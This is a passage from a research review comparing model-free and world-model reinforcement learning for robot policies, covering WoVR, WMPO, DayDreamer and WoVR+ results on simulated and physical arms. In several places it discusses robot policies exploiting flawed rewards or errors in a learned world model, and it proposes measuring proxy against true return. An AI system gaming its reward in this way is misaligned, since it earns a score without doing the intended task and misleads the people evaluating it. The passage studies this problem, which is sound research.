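| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% | 96.0% |

WMPO did not improve performance on the long tasks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a less reliable world model cannot support training over long horizons, which is consistent with how errors compound in a rollout. From the strong start, the differences were smaller in percentage points, but WoVR still removed about two thirds of the remaining failures.

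### Where WoVR's gain came from

Jiang and colleagues also removed the protections one at a time, on two of the four sets of tasks. The full method averaged 82.5 per cent. Starting every rollout at the beginning of the task lowered the average to 79.7 per cent. When all 2,500 attempts came from the starting policy, so that the model had no data from the improved policy, the average was 77.5 per cent. With only 1,500 such attempts, it was 75.8 per cent. Adding data from the improved policy therefore helped more than adding the same amount from the starting policy.

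WMPO averaged 66.6 per cent on the same tasks, so WoVR was well ahead even without the refresh. Part of the difference may come from WoVR's video model, which is larger and made more accurate predictions in separate tests.

Before the refresh, success inside the video model could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind. The two agreed better afterwards. Model exploitation would produce a widening gap like this, although mistakes by the success classifier could contribute to it.

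### Results on physical robots

Jiang and colleagues then tested WoVR on two physical arms, with three tasks each and 30 trials per task. On a Franka Panda, average success was 51 per cent for the starting policy, 64 per cent after WMPO and 80 per cent after WoVR. On an AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, the averages were 16, 19 and 29 per cent. Practice in a video model therefore improved performance on real hardware, but these trials did not include a model-free learner for comparison.

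Zhu and colleagues compared a model-free method with a model-based one, WMPO, on a real robot that had to fit a square onto a peg with 5 millimetres of clearance. Both methods learned from the same 128 real attempts. The model-free method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), trains a policy on pairs of successful and failed attempts. In 30 trials each, the starting policy succeeded 16 times, DPO 18 times and WMPO 21 times. The difference of three successes between DPO and WMPO could easily be chance.

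The simulated tests are more informative. With 1,280 attempts per task, WMPO raised average success from 33.6 to 57.6 per cent, while direct GRPO reached 37.1 per cent and DPO 42.4 per cent. With 128 attempts, WMPO raised success to 47.1 per cent, while GRPO didn't improve the policy.

### When direct practice has no limit

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), the successor to WoVR, tests a model-free learner that can practise for as long as it needs. It builds a video model that predicts the views from three cameras, and compares practice in that model with direct practice on two simulated tasks, adjusting a bottle and pressing a bell. The two methods differed only in where the policy practised, and used the same starting policy, reward model and GRPO settings. The table gives success from 256 random starting positions.

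| Where the policy practised | Bottle | Bell |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Simulator, with limited attempts | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| WoVR's video model, adapted to three cameras | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| WoVR+ | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| Simulator, until learning levelled off | 94.5% | 98.8% |

Unlimited direct practice gave the best results on both tasks. The world model needed fewer simulator attempts but did not lead to a better final policy. The methods ranked in the same order when policies used a single camera, with a wider gap between WoVR+ and unlimited practice.

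On physical robots, Zhou and colleagues trained one policy for six tasks, including folding a towel and moving a test tube between racks. Average success rose from 39.2 to 55.8 per cent, with 20 trials per task. On a longer task, packing a phone into a box in four stages, which takes about 70 seconds, success rose from 6 to 15 out of 20.

In the phone task, the video model increasingly overestimated how often the later stages would succeed when imagined rollouts began at the start of the task. Its estimates were closer to reality when each stage began from recorded images. Again, there was no model-free learner on the physical robots.

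### Two answers from the same robot

Two 2022 papers from Berkeley, both using the four-legged Unitree A1 robot, show how much such comparisons depend on the set-up. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained the robot with Dreamer directly on the hardware. It started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. SAC, which is model-free, learned only to roll over.

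Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, used a model-free learner built on SAC to teach the same type of robot to walk in 20 minutes. The learner needed about 20,000 steps of experience, compared with 72,000 for Dreamer.

The tasks differed, so we can't conclude from these figures that the model-free method was faster. Smith and colleagues' robot used a separate learned policy to stand up after a fall, so it only had to learn to walk. They also limited how far each joint could move, which they found crucial. Normalising the critic's network let them update it up to 20 times as often for each step of experience without the usual overestimation. None of these components was new, so SAC's failure in the *DayDreamer* test may have had as much to do with the set-up as with the lack of a world model. *DayDreamer* also reports only one training run for that test.

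Wu and colleagues also compared the methods on three other robots. On a wheeled robot rewarded at every step for being near its goal, a model-free method called DrQ-v2 did about as well as Dreamer. On two arms that had to move objects between bins, Dreamer learned the task in 8 to 10 hours, while the model-free methods learned only to pick up an object and drop it back into the same bin.

The reward values suggest that the dropping was poor optimisation rather than reward hacking. The arm earned 1 for a grasp, lost 1 for releasing the object in the same bin and earned 10 for placing it in the other bin. Picking up an object and dropping it in the same bin therefore earned 0 in total, while a transfer earned 11. The reward correctly favoured the transfer, so the model-free arms had optimised poorly, like the agent in Jueng's grid that entered the pit worth +5. Wu and colleagues think these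 methods needed more experience than they could collect. A study that only counted undesirable behaviour would have wrongly recorded the dropping as exploitation.

Dreamer's model made mistakes too. In one imagined rollout, an orange ball turned green. This was probably harmless because every ball earned the same reward, but it could have mattered if the task had been to sort the balls by colour.

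Some later comparisons keep more of the set-up the same. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) trains a physical soft arm to reach targets, using the same SAC implementation and reward formulation with and without a learned dynamics model. Without the model, SAC learns only from real transitions. The paper argues that a learned model reduces the amount of real data needed, partly because the robot can reuse the model for other tasks. *Q-Learning With World Models* (August 2026) reports that its method learned simulated arm tasks from less experience than strong model-free methods.

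### What equal data leaves unequal

Learners given the same number of real attempts can still get different amounts of training. In the WMPO experiments, one large GRPO update needed at least 512 attempts, so 1,280 attempts allowed only one or two updates. Zhu and colleagues also tried smaller updates and reported whichever setting worked better, but direct GRPO still got far less training than WMPO. For their six physical tasks, Zhou and colleagues collected 720 real attempts and then ran 50 updates with 512 imagined attempts each, for a total of 25,600, or about 36 for every real attempt.

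This difference matters because a flaw in the reward does more harm as training moves the policy away from its starting point, as the cabinet experiment by Luo and colleagues showed. If both learners had the same flawed reward, the one with a world model might exploit it more just because it had practised more, though it would also have had more opportunity to learn the intended behaviour. A fair test would compare the learners after equal amounts of optimisation as well as after equal amounts of real data.

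The number of attempts also excludes the world model's earlier training. Zhu and colleagues first trained their video model on a large collection of recordings from other robots, and WoVR adapted a general video generator with about five billion parameters, whereas direct GRPO used neither.

GRPO also needs more data than some model-free methods because it discards its attempts after each update instead of keeping them in a replay buffer. DPO, which reuses its data, beat direct GRPO in both simulated comparisons by Zhu and colleagues. The large gap between WoVR and direct GRPO is therefore bigger than the gain a world model would bring to a more data-efficient model-free learner.

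The source of the reward can also differ. A simulator can check directly whether a drawer is open. WMPO and WoVR train policies on generated images, where that check isn't possible, so they rely on classifiers. Dreamer also learns to predict rewards, while SAC receives them from the robot's software. A learner that does worse in such a comparison may have had a less accurate reward.

Model-free and model-based systems both have safeguards, but these are not equivalent. WoVR chooses where its rollouts start and refreshes its model. Dreamer keeps policy training from altering the world model, because Wu and colleagues expect that such changes would make the model's predictions too optimistic. Smith and colleagues' normalised critic guards against overestimating value, which is a different error. Comparing these systems shows how well each one works with its safeguards, but not how vulnerable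 each kind of learner is without them.

Details within one approach can matter more than the choice between approaches. In the phone task, Zhou and colleagues tried two versions that both began each stage from recorded images. The robot succeeded in 75 per cent of trials when it practised all four stages equally, but in only 20 per cent when it practised each stage in proportion to how often it normally reached that stage. With 20 trials per version, the exact difference is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain it.

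### Testing both learners with the same flawed reward

None of these comparisons deliberately used a flawed reward. Many reward the robot only for completing the task and then report its success rate. If the test for success has a loophole, a robot that exploits it gets a better published score.

The comparison by Zhou and colleagues comes closest in one respect, because both learners used the same reward model. The learner with unlimited direct practice reached a high true success rate, so any loophole in that reward model did little damage on those two tasks. But the published comparison gives only success rates, and measuring reward hacking would also require the rewards each policy earned.

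For a learner with a world model, three returns are needed: the proxy return the model predicts, $\hat{J}_{\text{proxy}}$, the proxy return the robot really earns, $J_{\text{proxy}}$, and the true return, $J_{\text{true}}$. If all three use the same scale, then

$$\hat{J}_{\text{proxy}} - J_{\text{true}} = \left[\hat{J}_{\text{proxy}} - J_{\text{proxy}}\right] + \left[J_{\text{proxy}} - J_{\text{true}}\right].$$

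The first bracket is the error in the model's prediction, and the second is the error in the reward. For the robot with the twenty blocks, the failed scoop has a gap of 20 (predicted 20, true 0), all from prediction error. The sweep has a gap of 12 (predicted 14, true 2), all from reward error. A model-free learner has only the reward error.

WoVR's training curves compare predicted success with true success, so they combine the world model's errors with the success classifier's. Running the classifier on real attempts would separate the two. Both errors also need to be tracked during training, since an error can be present from the start without growing as the policy learns.

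A general search, which was not thorough, found no study that gave model-free and model-based learners the same flawed reward and reported both proxy and true return. *HumanoidBench* ran both kinds of learner on the same rewards, some of which Meser and colleagues later found to be flawed, but it was not designed to measure which learners exploited those flaws.

Luo and colleagues' cabinet experiment already provides the model-free half of such a test. For the other half, researchers could train the same starting policy in a world model with the same reward model, then run it in the simulator. They would need to compare the two policies after equal numbers of real attempts and again after equal numbers of updates, because the policy trained in the world model would otherwise have had many more chances to learn to open the wrong drawer.
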